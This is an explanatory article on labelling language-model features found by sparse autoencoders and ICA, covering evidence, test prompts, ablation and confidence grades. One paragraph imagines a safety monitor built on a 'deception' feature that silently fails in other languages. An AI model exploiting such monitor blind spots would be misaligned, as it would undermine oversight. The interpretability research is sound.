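# How people label the features found inside language models: working labels, confidence grades and scales of interpretation

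## What is being labelled, and why it needs a label

Feature labelling is the practice of writing short, plain-language descriptions of a language model's internal units. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network computes by breaking it into parts that people can understand. The labelled units are mostly features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that a learning method has found. One run of the method can yield tens of thousands of features, each given as a list of numbers and an index, so a person or another language model has to look at when a feature is active and describe what it seems to respond to, such as "DNA sequences" or "the word *after*".

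### Tokens, layers and activations

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every token's list in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block of units called neurons transforms each list on its own. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next.

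The list of numbers at one token after one layer is an activation. (Many papers also call the value of a single feature its activation, so the meaning depends on context.) In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test bed, an activation has 768 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Multiplying the activation by any direction in that space, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives one number, which measures how far the activation lies along that direction. A passage of fifty tokens gives fifty such numbers. If the direction is meaningful, they will be large where the text contains whatever the direction represents and close to zero elsewhere.

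Single neurons, the most obvious directions to try, are hard to label because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, a mixture that no short description covers. They attribute this to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of text than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. If that is right, the directions worth labelling are combinations of neurons, and researchers need a method for finding them.

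### Two ways of finding directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, computes a value for every feature in the dictionary and sets negative values to zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation *x* from those values:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the value of feature *i*, *d*ᵢ is that feature's direction, and *b* is a fixed offset. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the feature values. The second penalty pushes most values to zero, so typically fewer than 1% of the features are active on a given input. The dictionary can have many more features than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on 8 billion activations from a model with 512 neurons, and studied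 one with 4,096 features most closely.

Independent component analysis (ICA) is an older statistical method that trains no dictionary. It takes a large collection of activations, subtracts the average, and rescales the space so that the values have the same spread along every direction and no correlation between directions. Then it rotates the axes until the values along each one are distributed as unlike a bell curve as possible. The reasoning is that values along a random direction blend many influences and so tend towards a bell curve, whereas values that stay near zero on most tokens and jump on a few do not. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, measure how far a distribution is from a bell curve with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve. In GPT-2 Small, they found a direction that responds to the word "after" and has an excess kurtosis of 298. The features ICA finds are called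 components. ICA returns at most as many components as an activation has numbers, so it finds far fewer features than an SAE. A component's score can be positive or negative, and each sign gets its own label because the two ends of the axis may respond to quite different text.

Neither SAEs nor ICA name the features they find. An SAE is trained to keep reconstruction error low and activations sparse, and ICA's objective depends on the shape of a distribution. Neither objective includes concepts such as "citation" or "Arabic". *SAGE* (2025) notes that the meaning of an SAE feature has to be inferred afterwards.

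### A feature as the annotator meets it

The main evidence is a set of activating examples, which are passages of text in which the feature takes a high value at a marked token. For feature 2937 in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied, the strong examples are long uppercase strings of the letters A, T, C and G, the notation for nucleotide sequences. Ten examples drawn at random from those with a value above 6.0 were all DNA. The feature is also active on spaced triplets such as TGG AGT, and on the punctuation just before the letters in 5'-TCT, where DNA would be expected to follow.

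Liu and Han's "after" component scores −22.7 at "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball" and −22.4 at the same word in a sentence about homework. The minus sign only determines which end of the axis the annotator labels.

Papers lay out the example passages differently. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) shows as many as 18 tokens on either side of the token that activates the feature most strongly. It marks that token, and separately marks any stretch that reaches 60% of its activation. The evidence sheet in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) has the five strongest passages and five more drawn at random from all those that activate the feature. The random passages are useful because, as Bricken and colleagues warn, many neurons with mixed meanings seem to have a single meaning to anyone who checks only their top examples.

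The annotator may also see the feature's output effects, meaning which tokens it makes more or less likely to come next. A quick way to estimate these is to pass the feature's direction directly through the weights that the model uses to compute logits, which gives one number per vocabulary token. For the DNA feature, the top tokens are combinations such as AGT and GCC, so both kinds of evidence support the same label. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, shows these numbers. For a feature in an early layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B labelled "URLs or website references in the text", the number is 1.97 for "www" and 1.60 for "WWW", while various closing brackets and quotation marks are among the most negative.

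This estimate is good for a one-layer model, where a feature acts on the logits almost directly. In a deeper model, later layers can change the feature's effect, so it is safer to change the feature's value, run the model and see how its predictions change. The text that activates a feature and the tokens it promotes also don't always match as neatly as they do for DNA. Neuronpedia labels a GPT-2 Small feature "phrases related to contrasting or opposing ideas", yet the tokens it promotes most are dashes and closing brackets. The feature may be active inside asides that end in a dash, or the label may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the list of promoted tokens alone.

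### What people use labels for

One use of a label is to read what a model represents on a particular input. Liu and Han ran GPT-2 Small on a sentence about a woman who stops at a bank to deposit a check. A component labelled "Financial" became active around "bank" and stayed active near "deposit", "withdraw" and "cash". The label lets an analyst see that the model has taken "bank" in its money sense rather than its river sense.

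A wrong label spoils this kind of reading. Neuronpedia labelled one Gemma feature "positive affirmations and encouragement". Liu and Han tested the feature on "She's passionate about books, travel, beauty, and all things cheese" and got a value of 99.5. A male version of the sentence gave 77.0, and a sentence about a man who likes cars, football and video games gave 40.75. They conclude that the feature is closer to a gendered narrative direction. Three sentences are weak evidence, and 77.0 for a man is still a strong response, but anyone who trusted the public label would have reported encouragement and missed the gender pattern.

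A label's accuracy matters more when people use it to audit a model or watch for unsafe behaviour. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, imagines a monitor built on a feature labelled "deception" that works in English but weakens in other languages. Karne's experiment used ordinary news, travel and children's text. Features whose labels described a topic or meaning failed to fire on Serbian versions of a sentence up to four times as often as on an English rewording, and their labels gave no indication of this. Karne treats the size of that gap as an upper bound, because the test used only features that had already fired on the English and Russian versions.

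Labels are also used to describe circuits, the networks of interacting parts that carry out a task inside a model. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives the best-known example. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and researchers traced by hand which parts detect the repeated name and which copy the other name to the output. Those parts were attention heads; later work builds circuits out of SAE features. Readers of a circuit diagram rely on the label at each node, so one bad label gives them a false account of the mechanism even if every connection is right. Some features are especially easy to mislabel. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature can have a precise role in directing attention, changing which earlier tokens the model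 draws on, without matching any recognisable token on the input or output side. A label based on activating examples would miss that role.

The third use is steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's value to change what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show how an accurate label can mislead here. One Gemma feature is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately did not steer the text towards that word, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Another feature, from a later layer, had "hair" and its variants as its top output tokens, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. The tokens that activated this second feature most strongly were not words for hair, so somebody picking features by what activates them would have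 chosen "primary" and passed over "hair".

Sometimes a user needs to know both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on text about business competition and promotes the concept of war. Together, these suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who amplified the feature knowing only the label "business competition" would not expect it to promote the concept of war.

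### No answer key

There is no known correct explanation of a feature to check a proposed one against, whereas anyone can check the label "cat" by looking at the photograph. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this the lack of ground truth. Nobody designed the features. The language model's training produced the activations, a second procedure produced the directions, and neither left a record of what they mean. The set of features is also unstable. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained from different random starting points shared only 30% of their features.

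For example, one Gemma feature on Neuronpedia has three machine-written labels: "phrases related to positive qualities or experiences", "'positive' and related terms", and "positive". The first would cover a happy holiday, but the other two might not. The output tokens support the narrower reading, since they include "PositiveButton", "(+)" and also "negatives", which has little to do with pleasant experiences. However, there is no official answer to confirm that reading.

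So a label has to predict which texts will activate the feature and which will not. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two hand-picked cases of labels that fail. Neuronpedia described one feature as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it at all; the feature turned out to concern the programming language Dart. Another had a label about third-person singular verbs, but it actually activated on the word "Hates" in film titles.

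When the proposed concept has a precise definition, a program can run the test on a large scale. Bricken and colleagues did this for a feature they took to respond to Arabic script, which is easy to recognise from character codes. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those where its value exceeded 5. Among the weakest activations the share was only 25%, so the label fits strong responses much better than weak ones. The program's test can also be wrong. For the DNA feature, it accepted only unbroken strings of the four letters, and in most of the disagreements they examined, the feature had responded to real DNA that the program rejected. They also admit to choosing features that were easy to check this way, and a concept such as "text about fantasy games" has no simple formula.

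### What goes on the record, and who writes it

Since a label is a guess that may need revising, a careful annotator records more than the label. Liu and Han's annotators, whose procedure of inspection and testing is the fullest in print, write down three things:

- a working label, the short description itself, which they hold as a hypothesis about the feature and not as a definition;
- a confidence grade (high, medium, low or unclear) for how well the label explains the feature's behaviour;
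- an interpretation type for the scale or kind of pattern, such as a single word, a phrase, a link to distant earlier text, or the genre of the whole document.

The "after" component, for example, has the grade "high" and the type "word". A component labelled "Gaming language" is also graded "high", but its type is "global" because it responds to the text's general setting rather than any particular word. Other researchers use simpler schemes. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, gives a few features short labels only to help readers follow its tables, and treats them as anchors for interpretation, not definitive names.

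Language models write most labels today by reading activating examples and describing the feature, because there are too many features for people to label easily. Kim and colleagues put the usual size of an SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 features. At five minutes a feature, labelling even the smaller number would take more than 1,300 hours for one layer of one model. Studies that inspect features by hand typically cover about a hundred.

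People still label features by hand because in automated labelling one language model usually writes the label and another scores it, so an error that both share can pass unnoticed. Hand-labelled samples give an outside comparison. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), for instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o describes and scores 100 random features for each method compared, and human annotators then check whether its judgements are reliable.

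## How a working label is written, tested and revised

Liu and Han's annotators study passages where a component has a high score and write a short label for it. They then test the label on new sentences they make up, some of which should activate the component if the label is right and some of which should not. When the results don't match the label, they rewrite it and test again. Most of these steps help prevent a particular mistake that is otherwise easy to make.

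The annotators do this in a browser tool called the ICA explorer. They enter a text, and the explorer lists the strongest components at each token, ranked by the size of their scores regardless of sign. ICA rescales the activations before finding directions, so scores on different components are roughly comparable. For each component, the explorer shows the signed score, the current label, the excess kurtosis, and the top-scoring passages with their source documents. It also shows the effective receptive field (ERF), which is the average number of tokens from the end of a text needed to make the component respond as it does to the full text. Links lead to components with similar directions in neighbouring layers. These are useful clues because a pattern often persists from one layer to the next, but annotators may be tempted to copy a neighbour's label without testing it.

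Liu and Han do not include the tokens a component promotes in the evidence for its label, so the annotators' labels cover only what activates the component. Neuronpedia, which now lists ICA Lens among its releases, does show promoted tokens on its standard feature pages.

### From the sign to a first label

ICA finds its directions by repeated small rotations, and in some layers a few directions are still changing when the fitting stops. Liu and Han keep these directions but flag them as unstable, and they include only settled ones in their random audit. Otherwise, an annotator might spend an hour describing a direction that a longer run would have changed.

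The annotator then chooses which sign to label. ICA assigns the positive and negative ends of a component arbitrarily. Someone who pooled the passages with large positive and large negative scores could see two patterns and invent a vague label to cover both. In the audit, the annotators labelled only the side with the single strongest example. The label "Scientific research, Citation", for example, describes the negative side of its component, so it doesn't explain what a large positive score means.

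Researchers who study neurons have started to treat positive and negative values separately too. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in an October 2026 essay that neurons are much easier to interpret than most of the field believes. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's value, so a neuron whose positive and negative values have unrelated functions can still count as two clean poles.

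The annotator then uses the ERF to decide how much text to read. The "after" component has an ERF of 1.0, so the token alone is usually enough. A Gemma 2 2B component labeled "Refer back to one of two recently introduced alternatives" has an ERF of 8.6. An annotator who read only the nearest few words would see the referring word but miss the two alternatives, and would probably mislabel the component.

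The annotator reads a fixed set of high-scoring passages, each with its target token, score and surrounding text. Fixing the set makes it harder to pick out passages that suit a hunch. If the pattern is still unclear, the annotator adds passages with middling scores, scores near zero and scores of the opposite sign, so that the label does not describe only the extremes. Adding these passages only when the pattern is unclear is a weakness, because a component whose strongest passages all look alike will seem clear, and the annotator may never look at the middling passages that would have shown a less simple pattern.

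The first label comes from this reading. Many first labels are just lists of words, such as "Water, Removed" or "Try, Hard". Some record a partial failure. For example, one Gemma component has the label "Apostrophe with unknown pattern" and the grade "unclear".

### Sentences that should not work

To test a label beyond the passages it came from, the annotator writes contrastive prompts, which are sentences that should activate the component and matched sentences that should not. The explorer shows whether the component appears at the expected token with the expected sign.

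The "after" component, which scores about −22 at the word "after", is the simplest case. When Liu and Han changed "after" to "when" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", the score at that word was only −1.0. "When" also introduces a time clause, so the component does not respond to time clauses in general. Changing "after" to "through" in "The puppy ran after the ball" gave +1.5, which is small and has the wrong sign, so the component does not respond to just any preposition in that position either. The sentences in each pair differ by only one word, so there is little doubt that this word caused the change in score.

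Pairs are harder to construct when the label covers more than a single word. The table gives the results for two more components of GPT-2 Small, with the longer prompts shortened. L7/C17 means component 17 in layer 7, and a rank of 1 means no other component had a larger score at that token.

| Component and label | Prompt | Should it activate? | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L7/C17, "Scientific research, Citation" | "Smith, J., & Lee, K. (2021)." | Yes | −9.480 | 1 |
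| | "Vaswani, A., et al. (2017). Attention is all you need." | Yes | −16.003 | 1 |
| | "Smith and Lee (2021) is a fictional patent citation…" | No | −2.051 | 14 |
| | "In 2017, Ashish Vaswani led the team that published Attention Is All You Need…" | No | +0.114 | 639 |
| L10/C368, "Gaming language" | "Don't fight before dragon unless our jungler has Smite up…" | Yes | +21.492 | 1 |
| | "If the tank does not kite… the healers get overwhelmed by the damage." | Yes | +16.429 | 1 |
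| | "Don't leave before dinner unless everyone has arrived…" | No | +0.158 | 634 |
| | "If the manager does not delegate… the team gets overwhelmed by the workload." | No | −0.328 | 471 |

For the citation component, the most informative control is the sentence about Ashish Vaswani. The component hardly responds to it, even though the sentence is about a famous research paper and has the same author, year and title as the reference above it. The topic of research, the researcher's name and the title are therefore not enough to activate the component, which counts against the "Scientific research" half of the label.

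The result for the patent sentence is harder to interpret. The sentence keeps the two surnames and the bracketed year, and contains the word "citation", but in ordinary prose. It scores between a fifth and an eighth as high as the real references, which suggests that the component depends on the initials, commas and full stops of a reference list. However, "Smith and Lee (2021)" is also a citation, in the form used in the body of a paper. An annotator who read the label literally could have expected this sentence to activate the component. When a label is vague, annotators can decide after seeing the score whether a sentence should have activated the component.

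The four prompts fit the label "entry in a reference list", but they also fit a narrower one. A second expert, whom Liu and Han asked to check the high-confidence labels, suggested "scientific reference-title final period". If the component responds at that closing full stop, the controls show that it fails to respond at many others, since both controls end with one. But the new label is too narrow for one of the original examples, "Smith, J., & Lee, K. (2021).", which contains no title even though the component still ranks first on it. The prompts also don't show that the reference has to be scientific. A reference to a detective novel in the same format would test that.

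The component's ERF of 2.0 is also a little odd, because two tokens cannot hold an author, a date and a title. By Liu and Han's standard, an ERF of 2.0 means that two tokens are enough, on average, to bring the component back among the 15 strongest with the right sign. Part of the response may come from something more local than a citation, such as a full stop after a certain kind of token, and the rest of the reference may make it stronger.

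The gaming prompts have better controls, which keep the sentence structure and change the subject. "Jungler" and "Smite" are terms from team battle games. The tank and the healers are roles in another kind of team game, and to kite is to lead an enemy around at a safe distance. The dinner sentence has the same negative command, the same "unless" clause and the same ending about saving one thing for another. The manager sentence has the same "if" clause and also ends with someone overwhelmed by something. Both control sentences score close to zero, so neither the grammar nor the advice-giving tone explains the response. In the tank sentence, the score of 16.4 is at the word "by", which has nothing to do with games, so the component must be responding to the words before it.

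Other labels, such as "combat", "team tactics" and "specialist jargon used by players", would also have predicted these four results. Both gaming sentences involve fighting, teamwork and slang, and the controls have no fighting or slang. A sentence about soldiers who should not attack before dawn could show whether the feature also responds to war, and a football manager's instructions could show whether it also responds to sport. The second expert, who wrote further prompts, changed the label to "video-game discourse". That is more exact than "Gaming language", which might include gambling, but the four prompts in the table fit both labels.

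### What the model has read so far

GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The annotator sees the whole of each passage and test sentence, and can mark a good label as wrong if they forget that later tokens can't affect the activation.

Liu and Han illustrate the problem with a paragraph in which the word "bank" occurs four times. Maya stops at a bank to deposit a check and later sits on a grassy bank by a river. The last sentence mentions a bank "with counters, accounts, and vaults" and then a bank "of earth holding the river in place". To a human reader, the fourth "bank" is obviously a riverbank. But the five strongest components at that token include "Financial" in layer 8 and "Investment" in layer 10. At that point the model has not yet processed the words "of earth". It has just processed a description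 of counters, accounts and vaults, followed by "then a", so a response from financial components is not surprising.

An annotator who judged by the full sentence would see a financial component active on "bank" in a sentence about a riverbank. They might lower the label's confidence grade or widen the label to "bank in any sense", and either change would make the record worse. Test sentences also need to give the clue before the target token. "She went to the bank to deposit a check" is a poor test of a financial label if the annotator reads the score at "bank", because the words that settle the meaning come later.

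Financial components are strong at the first "bank" in Maya's paragraph, although only "Maya stopped at the" comes before it. Liu and Han argue that these few words already support a financial reading. They may be right, but the word "bank" itself could also be responsible. In the embedding layer, before the model has used any context, the strongest component at every "bank" is "Bank, Mortgage". At the second "bank", which follows "sitting on the grassy", "Financial" still ranks third in layer 8, behind "Water" and a component for words that follow "on". The word therefore seems to activate financial components even when the context describes a riverbank, so an annotator should not take that activity as proof that the model is using the financial meaning.

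No single component stands for "riverbank" at that second occurrence. In layer 10 the list includes "Crouch, Sit", "Body Movement" and "Area, Field", and naming any one of them after the meaning of the whole phrase would be a mistake. Each label should cover only what that component contributes, which the annotator can find by looking at other texts where it is strong.

### Labels that come out too narrow

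An annotator reading the explorer's lists of strongest components can easily make a different mistake, assuming that a component responds to the word "bank" because it ranks first there. The annotator can check this by plotting the component's score at every token of a sentence. ICA Lens' *Future projects*, a page of research ideas from the same project, includes these trace plots in the evidence that the explorer already provides.

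The "Financial" component, C67 in layer 6, stayed active after "bank" in the sentence about Maya's trip. A detector for the word "bank" would have spiked only at that word. In a second sentence, about a woman studying at a library, the component's score stayed near zero. Liu and Han describe it as following a broader financial context.

The trace shows that the label "bank" is too narrow, but it doesn't quite establish whether the component responds to financial words or to financial context. "Deposit", "withdraw" and "cash" are all words about money in their own right, and "check" often is, so a component that responded to each word separately, regardless of context, would give much the same plot. To tell the two apart, an annotator could put "check" in a sentence about inspecting a car, or see whether the score stays high on the neutral words in between, such as "enough".

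Liu and Han conclude from the trace of C273, another component in the same layer, that it has to do with arriving somewhere or doing something for a purpose. Its score rises during "arrived at the library to study" and is highest near "to study". In the other sentence, it also responds where Maya stops at a place and waits in line to do something. An annotator who looked only at the peak might have written a label about grammar, such as "the word *to*". Two sentences are limited evidence, and Liu and Han treat conclusions from traces as hypotheses to test with further prompts. The published traces also plot the size of the score without its sign. Since labels apply to one sign only, the annotator has to check separately that all the bumps on the curve have the same sign.

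### Removing the earlier text

When a component seems to depend on text far before the current token, the annotator can delete the preceding text bit by bit and check whether the component stays active. This method, called context ablation, guards against attributing an effect of distant words to nearby ones, and against writing a label about the whole document when the component needs only the last two words.

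Component L8/C738 in GPT-2 Small shows why prompts alone may not be enough. It is labelled "Repetition of a prior section header", with the grade "medium". Liu and Han tested it with "### Section 1: Discovery ### Section 2: Analysis" and found a score of −11.2 at the "2", the largest of any component. They also tried a nonsense text, "Cat: maomao. Dog: wowowow? Cat: mamoa." At the second "Cat", the component scored −7.5 and ranked second.

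These two prompts differ so much that they exclude some alternatives. The cat text has no heading marks or numbers, so the component needs neither. The section prompt alone would also have fit "Repetition and number increases", the label of a Gemma component. The "2" in the section headings has not appeared before, so the component does not require the target token to be a repeat.

It is less clear what the texts have in common. "Cat:" is only loosely a section header, and the component might respond to the start of any new entry in a labelled list, whether or not the entry repeats an earlier one. In the cat text, "Dog" also starts a new entry but repeats nothing, so a high score there would be evidence against including "repetition" in the label. Changing the second "Cat" to "Cow" would test the same thing.

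Ablation tests the remaining part of the label, the word "prior". If the annotator deletes "### Section 1: Discovery" and the score at "2" stays high, the component does not depend on the earlier header. Its ERF of 7.7 suggests that the score would fall, because a shorter stretch of text often fails to reproduce the response. But the ERF is an average over other passages, so it can't show what would happen in this one.

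Deleting text moves everything after it closer to the start of the document, and some components respond to how early a word appears. One in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small is labeled "Early Doc Position", and components with similar labels are among the five strongest at Maya's first "bank" in most of the layers that Liu and Han show. A change in score after a deletion could therefore come from the lost words or from the new position. Replacing the deleted text with unrelated text of the same length would keep the position fixed.

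### Testing one's own guess

The person who proposes a label also writes the sentences that test it, so the controls cover only the rival explanations that person has thought of. The citation controls, for example, vary the format and the topic but never include a reference to something unscientific, perhaps because nobody thought of it.

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty when they show animals pictures to learn what a brain cell responds to. In the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, researcher Binxu Wang warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat can be misleading. People choose the test images by visual intuition, so they may never show the cell what it responds to most. Wang and Carlos Ponce used generative AI to create images guided by the cells' responses. A version for text would search for high-scoring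 sentences automatically, without starting from a label.

Cammarata's essay discusses a label that researchers may have got wrong for years. A neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and many took it as proof that networks pack unrelated ideas into one unit. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a pointed, V-shaped outline that cats' faces and cars share, while rounded shapes push its value the other way. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives some examples that support this: the neuron responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Somebody testing the label "cats and cars" would have had no reason to try a pool table. The dobermann is a good control because it is an animal's face without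 the right shape.

The example also shows how revision can go wrong. The easiest way to save a label that fails a test is to make it broader, and a broad enough label will cover almost any pair of examples. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. A broader label needs stricter controls. A feature labeled "Pointed shapes" must not respond to rounded cars, and one labeled "Gaming language" must not respond to other kinds of teamwork and conflict.

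Splitting the label is another option. *NeuronScope* (2026), an automated system in which several AI agents explain neurons, breaks a neuron's activations into separate meanings, groups these into clusters, and refines each explanation using the neuron's measured responses. Liu and Han's annotators write one label for each sign of a component, so if one sign had two unrelated patterns, they would have to join them with a comma or leave one out. "Water, Removed" may be such a case. The second expert shortened it to "water token", which either corrected the label or dropped a real pattern.

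That expert's check reduces the problem of self-testing because the expert, not the original labeler, wrote the new prompts. But the expert had already seen the first label. A stricter design would give the second person only the passages, have them write their own label, and then compare the two.

### When a label counts as finished

The annotator stops revising when the label is stable across the top examples, the prompts and, where relevant, the ablations. Liu and Han do not give a minimum number of prompts or a maximum score for controls. The project's main page, ICA Lens' *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, requires a revision when sentences that should work get weak scores or low ranks, but it gives no figures either.

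Whether the patent sentence passed is a matter of judgement. Its score of −2.05 is only about a fifth of the weaker reference's, which looks like a pass, but its rank was 14 out of 768, with the same sign as the references. The ERF calculation counts a component as responding if it is still in the top 15 with the right sign. By that standard, the patent sentence did activate the component, and the label needed another revision. Choosing a threshold before running the prompts would prevent annotators from adjusting it to suit the label.

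Some labels never become stable, so the annotators leave a "?", which counts as "unclear". Two components of Qwen 3.5 2B Base, L18/C1794 and L22/C511, are labelled inconsistently. Both are labelled "?" in a table that matches ICA components with similar SAE features. In the random audit, however, L18/C1794 is labelled "Study protocol" and L22/C511 is labelled "Either or, Whether or, One way or another", both with high confidence. The second expert supported these labels, with scores of 10 and 9 out of 10.

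Neither Liu and Han nor the ICA Lens project page explains the difference, and the page adds a third version by labeling L22/C511 "Alternative construction". The passages printed beside the question marks fit the high-confidence labels well. One is about a patient included in a study, and the other contains "how to determine whether they scrolled up". Somebody probably made the table before the labels were finished and never updated it. If the question marks were correct, the number of high-confidence labels in the audit would fall only from 127 to 125 out of 150. The lack of dates or a revision history is a more practical problem, because a reader who finds two versions of a label cannot tell which came last.

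Component numbers can cause a similar mix-up. Hugging Face's *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* describes a newer set of GPT-2 Small components, fitted on about 5.5 million tokens instead of the original one million. It states that component numbers are specific to one layer and one fit, so component 17 of layer 7 in the new set may have nothing to do with citations. To reuse the old label, someone would first have to find the matching direction in the new set, check its sign, and run the prompts again.

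## Confidence grades and scoring rubrics

When annotators stop revising a label, they still have to record how good it is, because readers can't tell from the label alone whether it predicts nearly every test sentence or fits only part of what the feature does. Liu and Han's annotators give each label one of four grades. Other researchers have used scores out of 14 or 100, or asked people to answer yes, maybe or no. These schemes measure different things, so a feature can do well on one and badly on another.

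### The four ICA Lens grades

Liu and Han define the grades as follows:

- high: the label consistently explains the behaviour that the annotator observed;
- medium: the label captures a clear pattern that is harder to summarise;
- low: the label explains only part of the behaviour;
- unclear: the label gives no reliable interpretation, or the annotator left it blank or wrote "?".

To see how often each grade occurs, they drew 50 components at random from each of three models and graded one sign of each.

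| Model | High | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

High grades make up 85% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 90%. The interval accounts only for chance in which components were sampled. A stricter annotator might have given far fewer high grades to the same 150 components, and these counts can't rule that out. GPT-2 Small has four more high grades than Qwen, but chance alone would often produce a gap of that size between two samples of 50, so the counts don't show a real difference between the models.

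"Medium" is the hardest grade to interpret, because its definition covers both how clear a pattern is and how hard it is to put into words. The label "'in', 'the', or 'to' following 'tell' or 'say'" fits the definition well, since the rule is precise but has no neat name. But "Number >10" and "Closing bracket in code" are also graded "medium", and they are as easy to word as most high-grade labels. The annotators presumably had some other doubt about them, perhaps because some closing brackets did not activate the component. No grade is clearly meant for an easily worded label that the annotator is only fairly sure of, so annotators may have used "medium" for these cases too. The difference matters to anyone using the labels, because a neat label that may be wrong is less safe to rely on than a clumsy label for a clear pattern.

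The grades "low" and "unclear" are also hard to tell apart. The label "Apostrophe with unknown pattern" explains part of what its component responds to, which fits the definition of "low", but it is graded "unclear". The label "Certain name" is about as uninformative but is graded "low".

### A rubric with 14 points

An earlier scheme, which Bricken and colleagues published in 2023, scores several judgements separately. The annotator first forms an interpretation from two kinds of evidence: examples at all levels of activation, and the tokens that the feature promotes. The annotator then gives points for:

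- confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3);
- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (0 to 5);
- how well the promoted tokens fit it (0 to 3);
- a clear gap in effect size between the promoted tokens that fit and those that don't (0 or 1);
- how specific the interpretation is (0 to 3).

The maximum score is 14, not 15, because a feature with full marks for its promoted tokens has no misfits and so can't receive the extra point.

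The ICA Lens grades don't account for labels that are too broad, but the rubric does by giving points for specificity. If someone labels a feature "text", every activating token fits, so by the definition above the label "consistently explains" the behaviour. On the rubric, the label would get five points for fit and none for specificity.

Adding up the points loses some of this detail. An annotator might be sure of a vague interpretation that fits every activating token but none of the promoted ones, which gives 3 + 5 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 9. Another might be unsure of a fairly specific interpretation that fits the promoted tokens perfectly and the activating tokens moderately, which gives 1 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 2 = 9. Both totals are above 8, and Bricken and colleagues found features above that level "quite interpretable", though they call the threshold very subjective.

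Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote the study and helped to write the rubric, did all the scoring. He scored a random set of features and neurons without being told which were which. This mattered because the study argued that features are easier to interpret than neurons. The blinding may have been imperfect, since a neuron with a jumble of unrelated examples could be easy to recognise.

The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about the neuron. The median for features leaves out 460 of the 4,096 features, which the study had already set aside because they were never active on the 100 million examples, or were extremely rarely active and had other odd properties.

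### Strong and weak activations

The team divided the range between zero and each feature's highest value into 11 equal intervals and drew examples evenly from them. Jermyn scored intervals separately, rather than giving each feature a single score based on its best examples. For each interval he scored, he judged whether the examples fitted the interpretation of the feature as a whole. The work was slow, and he scored 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons, about two and a half for each.

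Sampling examples from equal intervals of activation can reverse an annotator's verdict on a label. For example, a neuron's twenty strongest examples might all be lines of dialogue, while its moderate examples are a mixture of citations and Korean text. An annotator who saw only the strongest examples would confidently write "dialogue". An annotator who went through the intervals would find that the label fits only the top one or two. Purely random sampling would cause the opposite problem, because most activations are usually weak and the sample might include hardly any strong ones. Sampling from every interval makes sure that the annotator sees both strong and weak examples.

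The features also fitted their interpretations better at high values than at low ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the SAE's direction may be at a slight angle to the one it should have found, which would make the feature respond weakly to unrelated text. Alternatively, the feature may have several meanings, only one of which produces high values. In either case, a single grade per feature hides the decline. The Arabic feature from the same study, for example, would deserve a high grade for its strongest activations and a poor one for its weakest.

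### Labels that fit a meaningless network

Bricken and colleagues also tried their rubric on a version of their language model with randomly shuffled weights. They trained an SAE on this version and scored the SAE's features. Some scored zero, and the rest scored above zero but lower than the features of the original model.

Many features of the shuffled network are active on only one token. They are very easy to label, because even random weights turn the same token into roughly the same numbers each time. They lose points on the rubric because the tokens they promote make no sense, but one could still earn full marks for confidence, fit and specificity, a total of 11 points. An automated score based only on activations gave the shuffled network's features a higher median than the real network's.

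Liu and Han's ICA Lens grades ignore promoted tokens, so a component that responds to a single word for trivial reasons isn't graded lower for it. A high grade for "Semicolon" shows that the component responds to semicolons, but not that the model uses the component for anything.

### Ratings from groups of people

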